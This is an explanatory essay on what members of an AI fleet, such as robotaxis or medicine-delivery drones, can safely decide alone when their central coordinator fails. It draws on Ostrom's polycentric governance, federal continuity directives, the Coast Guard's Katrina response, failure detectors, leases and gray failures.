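# What an AI fleet can safely decide when its central coordinator fails

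## AI fleets, their coordinators and Ostrom's polycentric governance

An AI fleet is a set of AI agents, physical or software, that serve one operator and share tasks or resources. Robotaxis are the most visible kind, but delivery drones and a team of language-model agents working through one company's orders are also fleets. Many fleets have a coordinator, a central agent or service that assigns tasks, allocates shared resources and settles conflicts between members. When the coordinator fails, the members still have fuel, cargo and customers to manage, so they need rules, set beforehand, for what they may decide alone. Political scientists have long studied how groups govern themselves without a single head, which they call polycentric governance, and emergency managers have drawn on similar ideas. It is less clear whether any of these ideas apply to machines.

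AI fleets are already large. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Two months earlier, it had recalled almost 4,000 vehicles (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

### What a coordinator does

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 pushed the coordinator of Waymo's robotaxi fleet to its limit. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from the company before moving. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the blackout, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers long enough to add to the congestion. No single car could have arranged the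 company's next step, which was to direct the whole fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to their depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street meant working out which car to free first. That is difficult for a system that handles each car as a separate case. Waymo's remedy was a software update that lets its cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, which in effect moves a decision from the coordinator to the car.

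A smaller, invented fleet makes it easier to see which decisions can move away from the coordinator. In this example, a flood has closed the roads to a district's clinics, so twelve drones fly medicine to them, four in each of zones A, B and C. All the medicine comes from one depot, which holds 60 doses. When a clinic asks for medicine, a drone promises a number of doses, then collects and delivers them. To reach the depot, it must use a landing corridor that is safe for only one drone at a time. A coordinator in the cloud assigns drones to clinics, keeps the running total of promised doses and gives out turns in the corridor.

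The fleet must never promise more than 60 doses in total or have two drones in the corridor at once. Conditions like these, which must always hold across the whole fleet, are called invariants. No zone can check either one using only its own information. If the coordinator's last message showed all 60 doses free and each of the three zones then promised 25, the fleet would have promised 75, even though each zone stayed well under 60.

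### Four ways to lose a coordinator

The coordinator may have stopped working entirely, for example because its server lost power. Nothing then keeps the total or assigns turns, and all three zones stop receiving instructions at once. Whatever the drones decide, no central decision will contradict it.

The link to the coordinator may also fail while the coordinator keeps running. If the flood takes down the radio mast in zone A, the coordinator still serves B and C. It may give A's turns in the corridor to other drones, or let B promise doses that A was counting on. From inside zone A, this looks the same as a failed coordinator, but it is more dangerous because the coordinator is still making decisions, using different information from zone A's.

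Outsiders can also find it hard to tell a failed coordinator from a cut link. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan and could not move. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that police had described a "system failure" and that the cause was still under investigation. Apollo Go's customer service blamed the network, according to local media reports relayed by the trade site EVMagz. A system failure would fit a failed coordinator and a network fault would fit a cut link, but neither account is firm enough to establish which occurred.

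An overloaded coordinator answers late, as in San Francisco, which can be worse than not answering at all. If permission to enter the corridor at 10.05 arrives at 10.09, a drone that simply obeys will enter during another drone's turn.

The last possibility is that an intruder has taken over the coordinator. The messages arrive on time and in the right form, but one of them directs the drones to deliver all 60 doses to a single address. Because messages keep arriving, a rule that lets the drones act alone only when messages stop gives no protection.

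An agent has lost contact when it gets no usable instructions from the coordinator, whatever the cause. The coordinator may have stopped working, the link may be cut, or the coordinator may be so overloaded that its answers come too late to use. If the coordinator has been captured, an agent loses contact in this sense only after it finds a reason to stop accepting the coordinator's orders.

### What polycentric governance means

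In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) argued that different public services call for organisations of different sizes. They disagreed with mid-twentieth-century American reformers, who thought the typical metropolitan area had too many governments and wanted a single large one, nicknamed "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called the existing mix of cities, counties and special districts a polycentric political system.

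Thiel (2017) quotes their definition at length in *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges*. "Polycentric" means "many centers of decision-making which are formally independent of each other". These centres form a system to the extent that they take one another into account. They may do so by competing, making contracts and cooperating, or using central mechanisms to resolve conflicts, and their behaviour then becomes consistent and predictable.

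The 1961 definition mentions central mechanisms, so it leaves room for a centre. In a footnote, Ostrom and colleagues grant that collaboration and competition between units can do harm, and may then require some central decision on behalf of the whole area. This matters a good deal for a fleet, because drones that lose their coordinator lose their means of settling disputes along with their means of assigning tasks, whereas two quarrelling suburbs can go to court.

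In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) conceded that the article he had co-written neglected the common rules under which independent units deal with one another. To fill the gap, he drew on Michael Polanyi's distinction between two kinds of order. In a directed order, a superior A commands subordinates B1 to Bn, and in the extreme case may command B2 to destroy B3. In a polycentric order, many units act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules, and no single office has the final monopoly of force.

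A fleet under a coordinator is a directed order, and in the extreme case, whoever captures the coordinator can steer one drone into another. Ostrom argued that the centre of a directed order becomes overloaded and loses control unless the people at the top are all-knowing and the people below are perfectly obedient. His argument also fits San Francisco rather well, since the centre there became overloaded even though robotaxis come closer to perfect obedience than any civil service.

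McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, lists six ways polycentric arrangements can go wrong, among them coordination failures, built-in inequalities between groups and complexity. His evidence in their favour comes from studies of policing in American metropolitan areas, which found that residents of the more polycentric areas felt safer and thought better of relations between the police and their community. Those studies concern standing institutions with years to adjust, so they have little bearing on a ten-minute outage. For AI fleets, this literature is useful mainly for its account of how people divide up the right to decide.

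### Elinor Ostrom's eight principles

The most detailed account is the work of Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and collaborator, who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics. She studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, which many people use and any of them can exhaust. Some communities had kept such resources going for centuries. Elinor Ostrom (2009), in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, recalls spending weeks in search of the specific rules that the successful cases had in common, and finding none. She then looked for regularities at a more general level, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she set out eight:

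1. Everyone can tell where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. What users take out is in proportion to what they put in, and the rules suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties for breaking a rule depend on how serious the offence is and on its circumstances.
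6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside governments leave the users' right to organise themselves alone.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, small organisations sit inside larger ones, and each layer does part of the governing.

By 2008 Elinor Ostrom's student Michael Cox had coded 33 papers in which other researchers tested the principles on their own cases. Twenty-four supported the principles moderately or strongly, four were neutral, and five went against them, one strongly. That is a good record for such a general list. Ostrom still warned against using the list as a blueprint, and doubted that any such list could be both necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution. The cases also involved natural resources and human users.

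The third and seventh principles together give local people the right to make rules, which is more than a right to use things. Ostrom and Edella Schlager split property into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. Schlager found that inshore fishers who held the first three could organise themselves, and that the right to sell mattered less than the literature had claimed. In these terms, an ordinary drone has the right to enter the depot and "harvest" doses, but not the right to manage, because it cannot change the rule for taking them.

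Two forests in Nepal suggest that a forest does better when its users have the right to manage it. At Jyalachitti, the state handed the forest to a user group in 1992, the group wrote its own rules, and the trees grew back. At Dhulikhel, the forest stayed under a government office, the users had no way to express a view on the rules, and the forest's condition was getting worse. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of rule-making, because the two places also differed in their penalties and ways of settling disputes.

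State recognition of a group's right to organise matters because, without it, any member who loses a vote can call in the authorities against the rest. The group then has to decide everything unanimously, which is slow. Four drones would be in much the same position if the coordinator could later cancel their agreements at the request of any one of them.

Graduated penalties, the fifth principle, puzzled Ostrom. She had spent 15 years on police research, where the standard advice was to make the expected penalty larger than the gain from an offence. In many of the lasting systems, the first penalty was far too small for that. In one Nepali village, when three adult members of the irrigation system agreed that a farmer had ignored a warning, they could take one of the farmer's cows and pen it in the middle of the village, where the neighbours would all see whose it was. The council gave out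 the milk, and the farmer could get the cow back for a modest fee. Ostrom explains that the first penalty works mainly as information. The offender learns that others noticed, and everyone else learns that somebody is checking. People who cooperate only as long as others do need that assurance. Software agents don't feel embarrassed in front of neighbours, so separate evidence is needed that small first penalties would work for them.

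The eighth principle, nesting, fits the drones most directly. In a large irrigation system, the rules that divide water among the main branches may differ from those that divide it among farmers along one channel. McGinnis (2011) says in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance* that a dispute should go to the smallest unit that contains everyone it affects. If two drones in zone A propose to swap clinics, and the swap affects nobody outside the zone, that unit is zone A. A promise of ten more doses affects every drone that draws on the 60, so the smallest unit is the whole fleet. Where no existing unit fits, people in a polycentric system may set up a new one, but this takes time and effort, as McGinnis stresses, and both are scarce during an outage.

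### Two words that mislead

Ostrom's fifth principle, graduated sanctions, concerns penalties for people who break rules. Designers of autonomous systems often plan a series of reduced modes, in which a drone that loses contact first continues its task, then holds its position, then withdraws and finally stops. Ostrom's principle does not justify these steps, because a drone that holds its position has not broken a rule. Stepwise fallback belongs to emergency and continuity planning, which means deciding in advance who does what when headquarters cannot act, and its justification has to come from that field.

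*A Role for Cooperatives in Managing and Governing Common Pool Resources* (Allen, 2013) distinguishes polycentric from decentralised systems by where their units' authority comes from. Treating the two words as synonyms is the second misunderstanding. In a decentralised system, a centre has handed out some of its authority and can presumably take it back. In a polycentric system, the units' authority never came from a centre. Allen's example is Lakewood, a new suburb of Los Angeles that faced annexation by the city of Long Beach in the 1950s. The residents incorporated as a city and bought police, fire and road services from the county by contract. A branch office of the county could have arranged the same street sweeping, but the county could also have closed the branch. That office would have had delegated authority, which a higher body grants, limits and can withdraw, whereas Lakewood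 had standing authority, which holds at all times without depending on anyone's decision.

A drone has no standing authority in this sense against its operator, who owns it and can rewrite its software overnight, but it can have such authority against the coordinator. The operator can build the drones so that no message from the coordinator cancels zone A's right to rearrange its own clinic visits. Vincent Ostrom accepted that a mainly single-centred system can contain polycentric elements. He also described the American constitution as a set of rules that a government cannot change on its own authority, and the coordinator is in roughly the same position with respect to the drones' built-in rules.

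How much the difference between delegated and standing authority matters depends on the type of failure. If the coordinator stops working or the link is cut, delegated authority works as well as standing authority, provided that the coordinator granted it beforehand. A captured coordinator, however, can revoke delegated authority but not standing authority. The drawback of standing authority is that a healthy coordinator can't overrule zone A either, even when it knows that a clinic in zone B is running out of supplies and needs A's drones. A designer who gives the zones standing authority assumes that a wrong or hostile coordinator will do more harm than a badly informed zone, which may be true for only one of the two cases, clinic visits or the corridor.

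When the four drones in zone A stop receiving usable instructions, may they swap clinics among themselves, promise ten more doses, or send one drone into the corridor? May one of them start giving orders to the rest? If the coordinator comes back an hour later, whose decisions hold? Would standing, nested authority of the kind the Ostroms described make the answers any safer than a good set of orders left in advance?

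## How emergency services act when headquarters is cut off

Emergency services face a problem like the drones' whenever a disaster knocks out their headquarters. US federal agencies prepare by writing orders in advance that name who will take over and limit what they may do. The US Coast Guard also plans ahead, but it has a legal right to rescue people without a disaster declaration, and it expects crews to act without instructions. It needed both in 2005, when Hurricane Katrina wrecked communications along the Gulf Coast.

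### Orders written in advance

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) sets out what each federal department and agency must have ready in case its work is disrupted. An agency first lists its essential functions, the parts of its mission that it cannot put off even in an emergency. For each one, it identifies the staff, equipment, data and buildings needed, and looks for any single failure that would stop that function. If the drones' operator made such a list, it would include delivering the doses already promised to clinics, but not compiling the month's flight statistics.

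The agency then writes an order of succession, a ranked list of who takes over a post if its holder dies, resigns or can't do the job. The list must have at least three successors, and it gives their positions rather than their names, so it stays valid when people change jobs. Where possible, one of them should work far from the others, since a flood that cuts off the director will probably cut off the deputy next door. The agency must also set criteria for when a successor steps in and a way to tell everyone else.

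A written delegation of authority sets out what a successor may do, any exceptions, the circumstances that start and end the power, how long it lasts and whether the holder may pass it on. Delegations usually go to positions rather than named people, but powers such as committing money or classifying documents may go to a particular person with the right training. Everyone who holds a delegation must be trained every year in the power and its limits. In a fleet, a similar delegation might allow one drone in zone A to reassign the zone's clinic visits for two hours, but forbid it to promise more doses or pass the power to another drone.

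An active trigger is a decision by the White House or the agency's leaders to put the plan into effect. A passive trigger applies when no leader is available to decide, and staff carry out the plan because conditions set in advance have been met. The directive lists events that may call for activation, such as severe weather, a power cut, a cyberattack or a shortage of staff, but each agency must write its own criteria.

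Good criteria for taking over from the director are hard to write because staff who have lost contact can't check whether the director is dead. They can confirm that headquarters hasn't answered on any channel for two hours, but this would also be true if their line were broken and the director were safe and still giving orders to everyone else. If someone took over then, the agency would have two people in command. A notice of the takeover would help only if it got through.

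In devolution, an agency transfers its authority and responsibilities from its usual staff to staff at a distant site who have trained for the job. The replacement staff must be performing the agency's essential functions within 12 hours of activation, and be able to continue for 30 days or until normal operations resume. The handover can be almost immediate because nobody has to travel, so devolution suits functions that cannot stop. An agency can also devolve its work briefly while its headquarters staff move to another building.

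Devolution can be full or partial. In a partial devolution, the agency transfers only selected functions and may send them to different sites. If headquarters can still pay its staff but can no longer track storms, only storm tracking has to move.

The field offices remain under central command in both versions. Devolution gives them a new headquarters, so the agency is still what Vincent Ostrom called a directed order. The new leaders hold delegated authority, and the plan must specify how and when control will return to the original leaders.

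The directive calls the return to normal work reconstitution. It has its own manager and team, and FEMA advises agencies not to give the manager other continuity duties. The team starts assessing the damage right after the disruption, while the substitute staff are still in charge. The agency has to confirm that it can perform every essential function at the restored or replacement site, and it moves operations, people and records there in order of priority.

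Agencies must also hold an exercise every year for each function that directly supports the nation's most critical needs, and every two years for their other essential functions. In a separate yearly exercise, they test whether somebody can still command the agency. Staff at the distant site must check once a year that their equipment works, and agencies must check their contact lists every month. An agency could meet all these requirements and still perform badly in a real flood, such as the one that tested the Coast Guard's plans.

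### The Coast Guard after Katrina

Hurricane Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005. More than 1,300 people died, and flooding in New Orleans trapped tens of thousands in their homes and on rooftops. *Coast Guard* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, credits the Coast Guard with saving over 33,500 of an estimated 60,000 stranded people. One passage in the review instead gives 60,000 as the number rescued by all agencies together, so the figures are a better guide to the Coast Guard's share of the work than to how many people it failed to reach. The first rescue came about nine hours after landfall, and three hours later some 29 Coast Guard helicopters were working over the city.

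The Coast Guard's legal authority to search for and rescue people is always in effect. Major federal assistance under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law, requires a presidential declaration, and the national response plan of the time applied only to "incidents of national significance". The Coast Guard did not have to wait for either decision because it had standing authority, in the sense used for the drones.

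GAO counts this as an advantage, but it can't have saved much time, because the president had already issued emergency declarations for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama by the day before landfall. Two congressional committees nevertheless criticised several federal agencies for their response, while the Coast Guard largely escaped criticism. So legal authority can be only part of the explanation.

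Planning probably helped too. Before the storm, the district headquarters moved from New Orleans to St Louis, and crews took their aircraft and ships out of the storm's path. The plan was for them to return and start searching once the storm had cleared, if their commanding officers judged it safe. A crew can see for itself that a storm has passed, so the weather worked much like a passive trigger that nobody had to signal. Coast Guard officials had expected communications to fail and had written plans that people could carry out alone or with little guidance from their commanders.

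No plan covers everything, so Coast Guard crews also had the commander's intent, an instruction that states the aims and leaves the methods open. For hurricanes, the aims were to protect personnel and equipment, carry out legal duties such as search and rescue, and reopen the waterways as soon as possible. The Coast Guard's principle of on-scene initiative also lets people act quickly within their authority without waiting for orders.

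In the clearest example, a junior pilot flew a C-130, a large four-engined aircraft, to New Orleans to inspect environmental damage. When she arrived, she realised that rescue helicopter crews could not talk to officials on the ground, including those at hospitals and landing areas. She gave up the inspection and used her plane as the area's first airborne radio relay between the crews and the ground. She had seen a problem that a distant commander might not have known about, and she knew which aims her choice had to serve.

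She still had less freedom than the suburb of Lakewood, because her authority came from the Coast Guard. On-scene initiative let her act without orders but did not give her the right to disobey them, so a superior who could reach her by radio could presumably have sent her back to the inspection.

Initiative is also less risky when colleagues can predict each other's actions. The Coast Guard trains its crews to common standards and sends inspectors to check, so that aviators who have never met can fly together. One helicopter crew in New Orleans had a pilot from Florida, a copilot from Alabama and a rescue swimmer from Alaska. Mechanics could repair aircraft from any station. This mattered because 1,981 of the 4,026 active-duty members who responded came from outside Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana.

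Those common standards applied only within the service. New Orleans had two separate command centres for search and rescue, one under the Coast Guard and the other under the Louisiana National Guard. The organisations did not always coordinate, and they lacked clear common guidance because the government had never fully integrated its national response plan with its national search and rescue plan. GAO concludes that some rescue operations were less efficient than they could have been. For example, two centres working from separate lists could both send a helicopter to the same roof while people on another roof waited.

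GAO warns that it may be difficult to pinpoint why the Coast Guard did so well. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with Coast Guard officials, who had good reason to credit their own principles. The Coast Guard also sent more than 45% of its aircraft to the Gulf Coast, and it carries out rescues every day, as few other federal agencies do. Separating these causes would require a comparison with a service that had the same resources and experience but no tradition of on-scene initiative.

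### The dispute over central command

*The Structure of Effective Governance of Disaster Response Networks* (Nowell et al., 2017) describes two schools of thought in an old argument about disasters. One attributes bad outcomes to failures of command and wants stronger central control. The other blames centralisation itself and would rather have the people on the ground coordinate directly with one another. From Katrina, supporters of central control can cite the two command centres in New Orleans, and their opponents can cite the C-130.

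In the US, nobody has the legal power to make every responder in a complex disaster cooperate. Emergency services there generally use the Incident Command System, which puts a single commander at the top of a hierarchy. At a large wildfire, the agency responsible for the burning land delegates authority to this commander in writing, and it can't delegate more than it has. If the fire spreads from a national forest to county land, the commander has little power there until the county signs a delegation too. The sheriff and the Red Cross stay outside the hierarchy throughout. The commander therefore gives orders to some responders and negotiates with the rest.

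Nowell and co-authors wanted to know what pattern of contacts would suit such a mixture. At a national workshop in 2012, they surveyed 25 commanders and deputies qualified to run the most severe incidents, a level that typically takes 25 to 30 years to reach. Each received a grid with the same list of responders along both sides and marked who should be in active communication with whom for the response to work. The researchers kept only the links that at least 75% of the commanders had chosen.

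The resulting network was sparse, with about 14% of all possible links. Its centralisation score was 0.51, on a scale where 1 would mean that every link ran through one person. The incident commander had the most contacts, 22, and could reach about 63% of the network directly. Ten people formed a tightly linked core, including two local forest officials from outside the visiting command team. Most of the others were at the edge, loosely grouped by type of work, such as local government or emergency response. The network had a correlation of 0.56 with an ideal core-periphery network, in which a dense centre has thinner links to everyone else, and the researchers call this a moderate fit.

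The fit was only moderate, partly because some people at the edge also had links with one another. Those links might keep information moving if the core failed. County and volunteer fire departments, for example, could pass messages between the wildfire crews and the emergency services. Fleet members that can talk only to the coordinator have no other way to pass messages if it fails.

All of this rests on the commanders' opinions, and nobody compared their ideal network with the results of real fires. The commanders may have put commanders in the middle because of their own role, and county emergency managers might have drawn a different network. The 75% rule also removes links that as many as two-thirds of the commanders considered vital. Several responders ended up with no links because the commanders could not agree on where they belonged. This disagreement is useful evidence of who might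 be left out of a real response.

Coyne and Lemke (2011) make a case for deliberately dispersing authority in *Polycentricity in Disaster Relief*, which considers relief from the federal government, local governments, private organisations and individuals. Like Vincent Ostrom, they count independent units as a polycentric order only if the units share a set of rules. By that standard, the two command centres in New Orleans were hardly polycentric. Each could act on its own, but the national plans that should have given them common rules did not fit together.

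Behnke (2024), in *Coping With Turbulence and Safeguarding Against Authoritarianism*, explains why dispersed authority might help. Local units have information that the centre lacks, and they try different solutions, some of which will suit the new conditions better than others. They also provide redundancy, the spare capacity that lets a system survive the loss of a part. Parts that can take over one another's functions are cheaper than duplicates. The C-130, for example, stood in for ground communications. Behnke adds that contingency plans prepare people only for situations that somebody foresaw, so the plans have to leave room for interpretation.

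Behnke argues for "coordinated decentrality", partly because power that moves to the centre in a crisis may stay there, but she does not want every unit to act alone. Her main example is Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the heads of the state governments coordinated their policies through an informal body, the Minister-Presidents' Conference. The German states could meet and bargain throughout the pandemic, however, so their experience has limited bearing on units that have lost touch with one another.

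Behnke also acknowledges some evidence that centralised systems react faster. It comes from *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021), which covers up to 31 European countries in the first months of the pandemic. The study measured how many confirmed cases each country had, and how many days had passed since its first case, when it closed its schools or imposed a national lockdown. Countries that gave more authority to their regions tended to have more cases by the time they acted. Federal countries showed a similar tendency, though the estimate was less precise. This may be because national and regional leaders had to bargain, or because the centre struggled to collect comparable figures from every region.

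Toshkov and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects. Their main comparison of centralised and decentralised countries adjusted only for population, and it measured how quickly governments acted, not how well their measures worked. Speed was still valuable, because a few days' delay in March 2020 may have caused many deaths. But countries that scored one standard deviation higher on government effectiveness closed their schools later in their outbreaks, when they had nearly three times as many cases. The researchers suggest that governments with weaker health systems acted early because they knew their limits.

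Both sides of the argument mostly assume a working centre. A national government can close every school in a day only if its orders get through, and state premiers can coordinate only if they can meet. The European comparison is therefore a reason to keep a fast coordinator while it is available, but it doesn't show what local units should do without one. The details of the Katrina response are more useful for that question.

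### Conditions for successful local action

Most rooftop rescues did not depend on one another, so a crew that chose its own roof was unlikely to interfere with another crew's work. It could still search a house that another team had already cleared, but a wasted trip is a smaller problem than a collision or a broken promise.

The Coast Guard handled shared resources differently. One senior officer, the Captain of the Port, had the power to close or reopen a port and normally consulted port authorities and industry before deciding. Three ports reopened four days after the storm, and the officers did not leave each ship to judge whether the channel was safe. The district's standing procedures also called for a ranked list of buoys and beacons so that repair teams would know which to fix first. When pollution inspectors needed planes, the Coast Guard rented commercial ones so that the inspectors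 would not compete with rescue crews for aircraft.

People acting on their own initiative also knew which rules still applied. According to Coast Guard officials, pilots stayed within the limit of eight flight hours in any 24, even at the height of the operation. Some rescue swimmers departed from standard procedure by going down in pairs, because hungry and frustrated survivors had begun to argue over who should leave first. One swimmer decided the order while the other helped people into the helicopter. This change made the work safer and was easy to reverse.

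Crews with permission to act could do little without fuel. The power cut had stopped the pumps, and shortages delayed supplies bound for Mississippi. Repair teams from another Coast Guard district brought their own fuel, food and equipment, so they could start work immediately. States may soon need larger reserves. In October 2026, the head of FEMA told state officials to prepare to handle most disasters without federal help, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026). That warning concerned money and emergency capabilities rather than the right to give orders.

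Crews were seldom completely cut off for long. Before Katrina, the Coast Guard had distributed satellite phones and placed a mobile communications unit nearby. After the storm, people sent text messages when calls failed and opened commercial email accounts when the Coast Guard's network was down, while volunteers from the Coast Guard Auxiliary set up another radio relay. Katrina is therefore better evidence of how crews act when contact is patchy than of how they act when they have none.

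It also helped when nearby agencies could still work. In New Orleans, police and firefighters joined the search teams as guides, and state wildlife officers described the areas the teams had to search. In Mississippi, where the storm had left more of the local emergency services intact, police and fire crews did much of the searching on the ground, and the helicopters finished within 36 hours of landfall. In New Orleans, where the flood was overwhelming and had destroyed much of that local capacity, boat rescues went on until 16 September.

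## How an agent can tell that the coordinator is lost

A drone needs a rule for detecting, from the signals it receives, that it has lost contact with its coordinator. The usual rule relies on heartbeats, which are short messages that a machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the drone treats contact as lost. A timeout is a simple passive trigger because it takes effect without an order from anyone.

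### What silence can show

Many small drones exchange messages in a format called MAVLink. On radio links, they typically send one heartbeat a second and treat the other side as disconnected after four or five fail to arrive, according to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*.

An agent can't tell from missing heartbeats what went wrong. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a manual page for an open-source autopilot, lists several reasons an underwater vehicle might stop receiving them, including the operator switching off the control station and the vehicle traveling out of range.

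*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) studies an extreme case in which every message eventually arrives but may take any length of time. The computers have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use timeouts, and one computer cannot tell whether another has died or is just very slow. The paper proves that no deterministic procedure can then guarantee agreement on even a single yes or no if one computer may stop without warning. The proof starts from a state in which both answers are still possible and shows that some order of message deliveries keeps both possible forever.

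Real drones have clocks, and radio messages seldom take an hour. Fischer and colleagues said that their result does not rule out practical solutions. But those solutions need a further assumption, usually about timing, that may not hold during a flood.

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) asked how much computers can achieve with a detector that makes mistakes. Each computer keeps a list of others that it suspects have crashed. If it receives an "is-alive" message from a suspect, it removes that computer from the list and waits longer for its messages in future. A good detector is complete, meaning it eventually suspects every crashed computer, and accurate, meaning it makes few false accusations. Agreement requires little accuracy. If most computers are working, they can agree as long as there is at least one working computer that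 they all eventually stop suspecting.

If the failure detector is too unreliable, a well-designed agreement procedure may stall, but it never produces conflicting decisions. Similarly, drones that wrongly suspect the coordinator has failed may sit idle, but they should not do anything that would be dangerous while it is still running.

Suppose the drones in zone A wrongly conclude that the coordinator has failed, and start assigning turns in the landing corridor themselves. There are now two decision-makers, and the coordinator gives the 10.05 turn to a drone from zone B while the drones in A give it to one of their own. If the coordinator has failed and the drones don't notice, they hover and drain their batteries, waiting for turns that nobody will assign.

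A longer timeout makes false alarms rarer but delays the response to a real loss. If the coordinator sends a heartbeat every second and the link drops one in ten at random, a drone that declares the coordinator lost after five misses in a row will raise a false alarm about once every 31 hours. A fleet of twelve drones will raise one about every two and a half hours. Real links often lose messages in clusters, for example when a drone flies behind a hill, so the true rate would probably be higher. Waiting for 60 misses would almost eliminate these alarms, but after a real loss, a drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover 900 metres on old instructions.

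Manufacturers have chosen very different waiting times. ArduPilot's copters wait five seconds by default, whereas DeltaQuad's drones wait 60 seconds by default before turning back, according to *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*. *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, from the manual for the PX4 autopilot, describes a wait in two parts. The timeout for the pilot's radio control has to be short, because the drone keeps following the last commands until the timeout ends. The drone can then hold its position for a while in case the link returns, before doing anything more drastic, so a brief false alarm only makes it hover.

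### How a lease settles who is in charge

A lease is a grant of authority that expires at a set time unless the holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a design for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server won't let anyone change the file without that computer's approval. If the holder stops responding, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

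The drones' coordinator could lease out each delivery for 60 seconds at a time. A renewal would go like this:

1. At 10:00:00, the drone notes the time on its own clock and sends a request.
2. At 10:00:02, the coordinator grants another 60 seconds and starts its own count.
3. At 10:00:09, the reply reaches the drone. It counts its 60 seconds from the moment it sent the request, so it has 51 left.
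4. The drone asks again well before the lease ends. If no reply comes, it gives up the delivery when its count reaches 60.
5. If the coordinator receives no further request, it waits slightly more than 60 seconds from the grant, then gives the delivery to another drone.

The drone counts from when it sent the request because it can't tell when, during those nine seconds, the coordinator granted it the delivery. If it counted from when the reply arrived, it would keep the delivery until 10:01:09, several seconds after the coordinator might have reassigned it.

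The extra time in the last step allows for imperfect clocks. If both clocks run within 1% of true time, the worst case is that the drone's clock is 1% slow and the coordinator's is 1% fast. When the drone has counted 60 seconds, about 60.61 seconds (60 ÷ 0.99) have really passed, and the coordinator has counted about 61.21 (60 ÷ 0.99 × 1.01). The coordinator must therefore count just over 61.2 seconds from the grant before it reassigns the delivery. The request's two-second journey adds a further margin.

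Gray and Cheriton describe the same dangerous combination of a fast clock on the side that grants the lease and a slow clock on the side that holds it. The opposite errors only waste time. The clocks don't have to show the same time of day, as long as their drift has a known limit, because the message can state how long the lease lasts instead of when it ends.

Once the coordinator has counted 61.2 seconds, it can conclude with certainty that the drone has given up the delivery. The drone may have crashed, lost its radio or be hovering normally, but in each case its right to deliver has ended. The drone can conclude the same without detecting whether the coordinator is still running. Neither needs a message from the other, because they agreed on the rule while they were still in contact. Chandra and Toueg describe a harsher method from an earlier system, Isis, which forced any wrongly suspected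 computer to crash and so made the suspicion true. A lease has a similar effect, but the drone loses only one task.

However, the right returns to the coordinator rather than passing to the drone's neighbours, so nobody can reassign the delivery if the coordinator has failed. A lease on the corridor would likewise leave it closed to everyone once the last holder's lease expired. Leases prevent conflicts by making the fleet wait, so they can't keep it working through a long outage.

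Shorter leases reduce the wait but require more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, a ten-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies up to date to a tenth of what checking before every use would have required. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Drones may need longer leases than office computers, since a ten-second lease would lapse whenever a hill blocked the radio for 15 seconds. A coordinator that restarts after a crash may have lost its record of the leases it granted. The simplest remedy is to store the length of the longest lease it has granted and wait that long before reassigning anything.

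A lease holder can still make a mistake if it pauses at the wrong moment. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that checks its lease, freezes while the computer clears out unused memory, and then acts after the lease has expired. Another check wouldn't solve the problem, because the program could freeze between that check and the action. Kleppmann's solution is to number each grant of the lease in increasing order and have the resource record the highest number it has received. If the holder of grant 33 resumes after the holder of grant 34 has acted, the resource rejects the older holder's request.

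A hatch at the depot could enforce this rule by staying shut for any drone with an old number. The landing corridor has no such barrier, so a drone should enter only if its lease leaves more than enough time to fly through.

An out-of-date check helped cause a long outage in October 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program confirmed that its plan for a list of network addresses was newer than the one in use, then hit unusual delays. By the time it applied the plan, another program had installed a much newer one, and the old plan overwrote it. A clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, along with every address for the affected region's main entry point to a database that many other services relied on.

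Programmers also make mistakes with the leases themselves. *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) cites faults in two database tools that could let a computer return outdated information. Users reported the faults in 2016 and 2024, and the developers had not fixed them when the paper appeared.

### A coordinator that answers too late

An overloaded coordinator may send its heartbeats on time while its answers arrive too late to use. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) calls this a gray failure, a fault that a system's users notice but its monitor does not detect. For example, the module that handles requests may be stuck while the module that sends heartbeats is still running. Based on experience with Microsoft's cloud, the paper says that gray failures are behind most cloud incidents.

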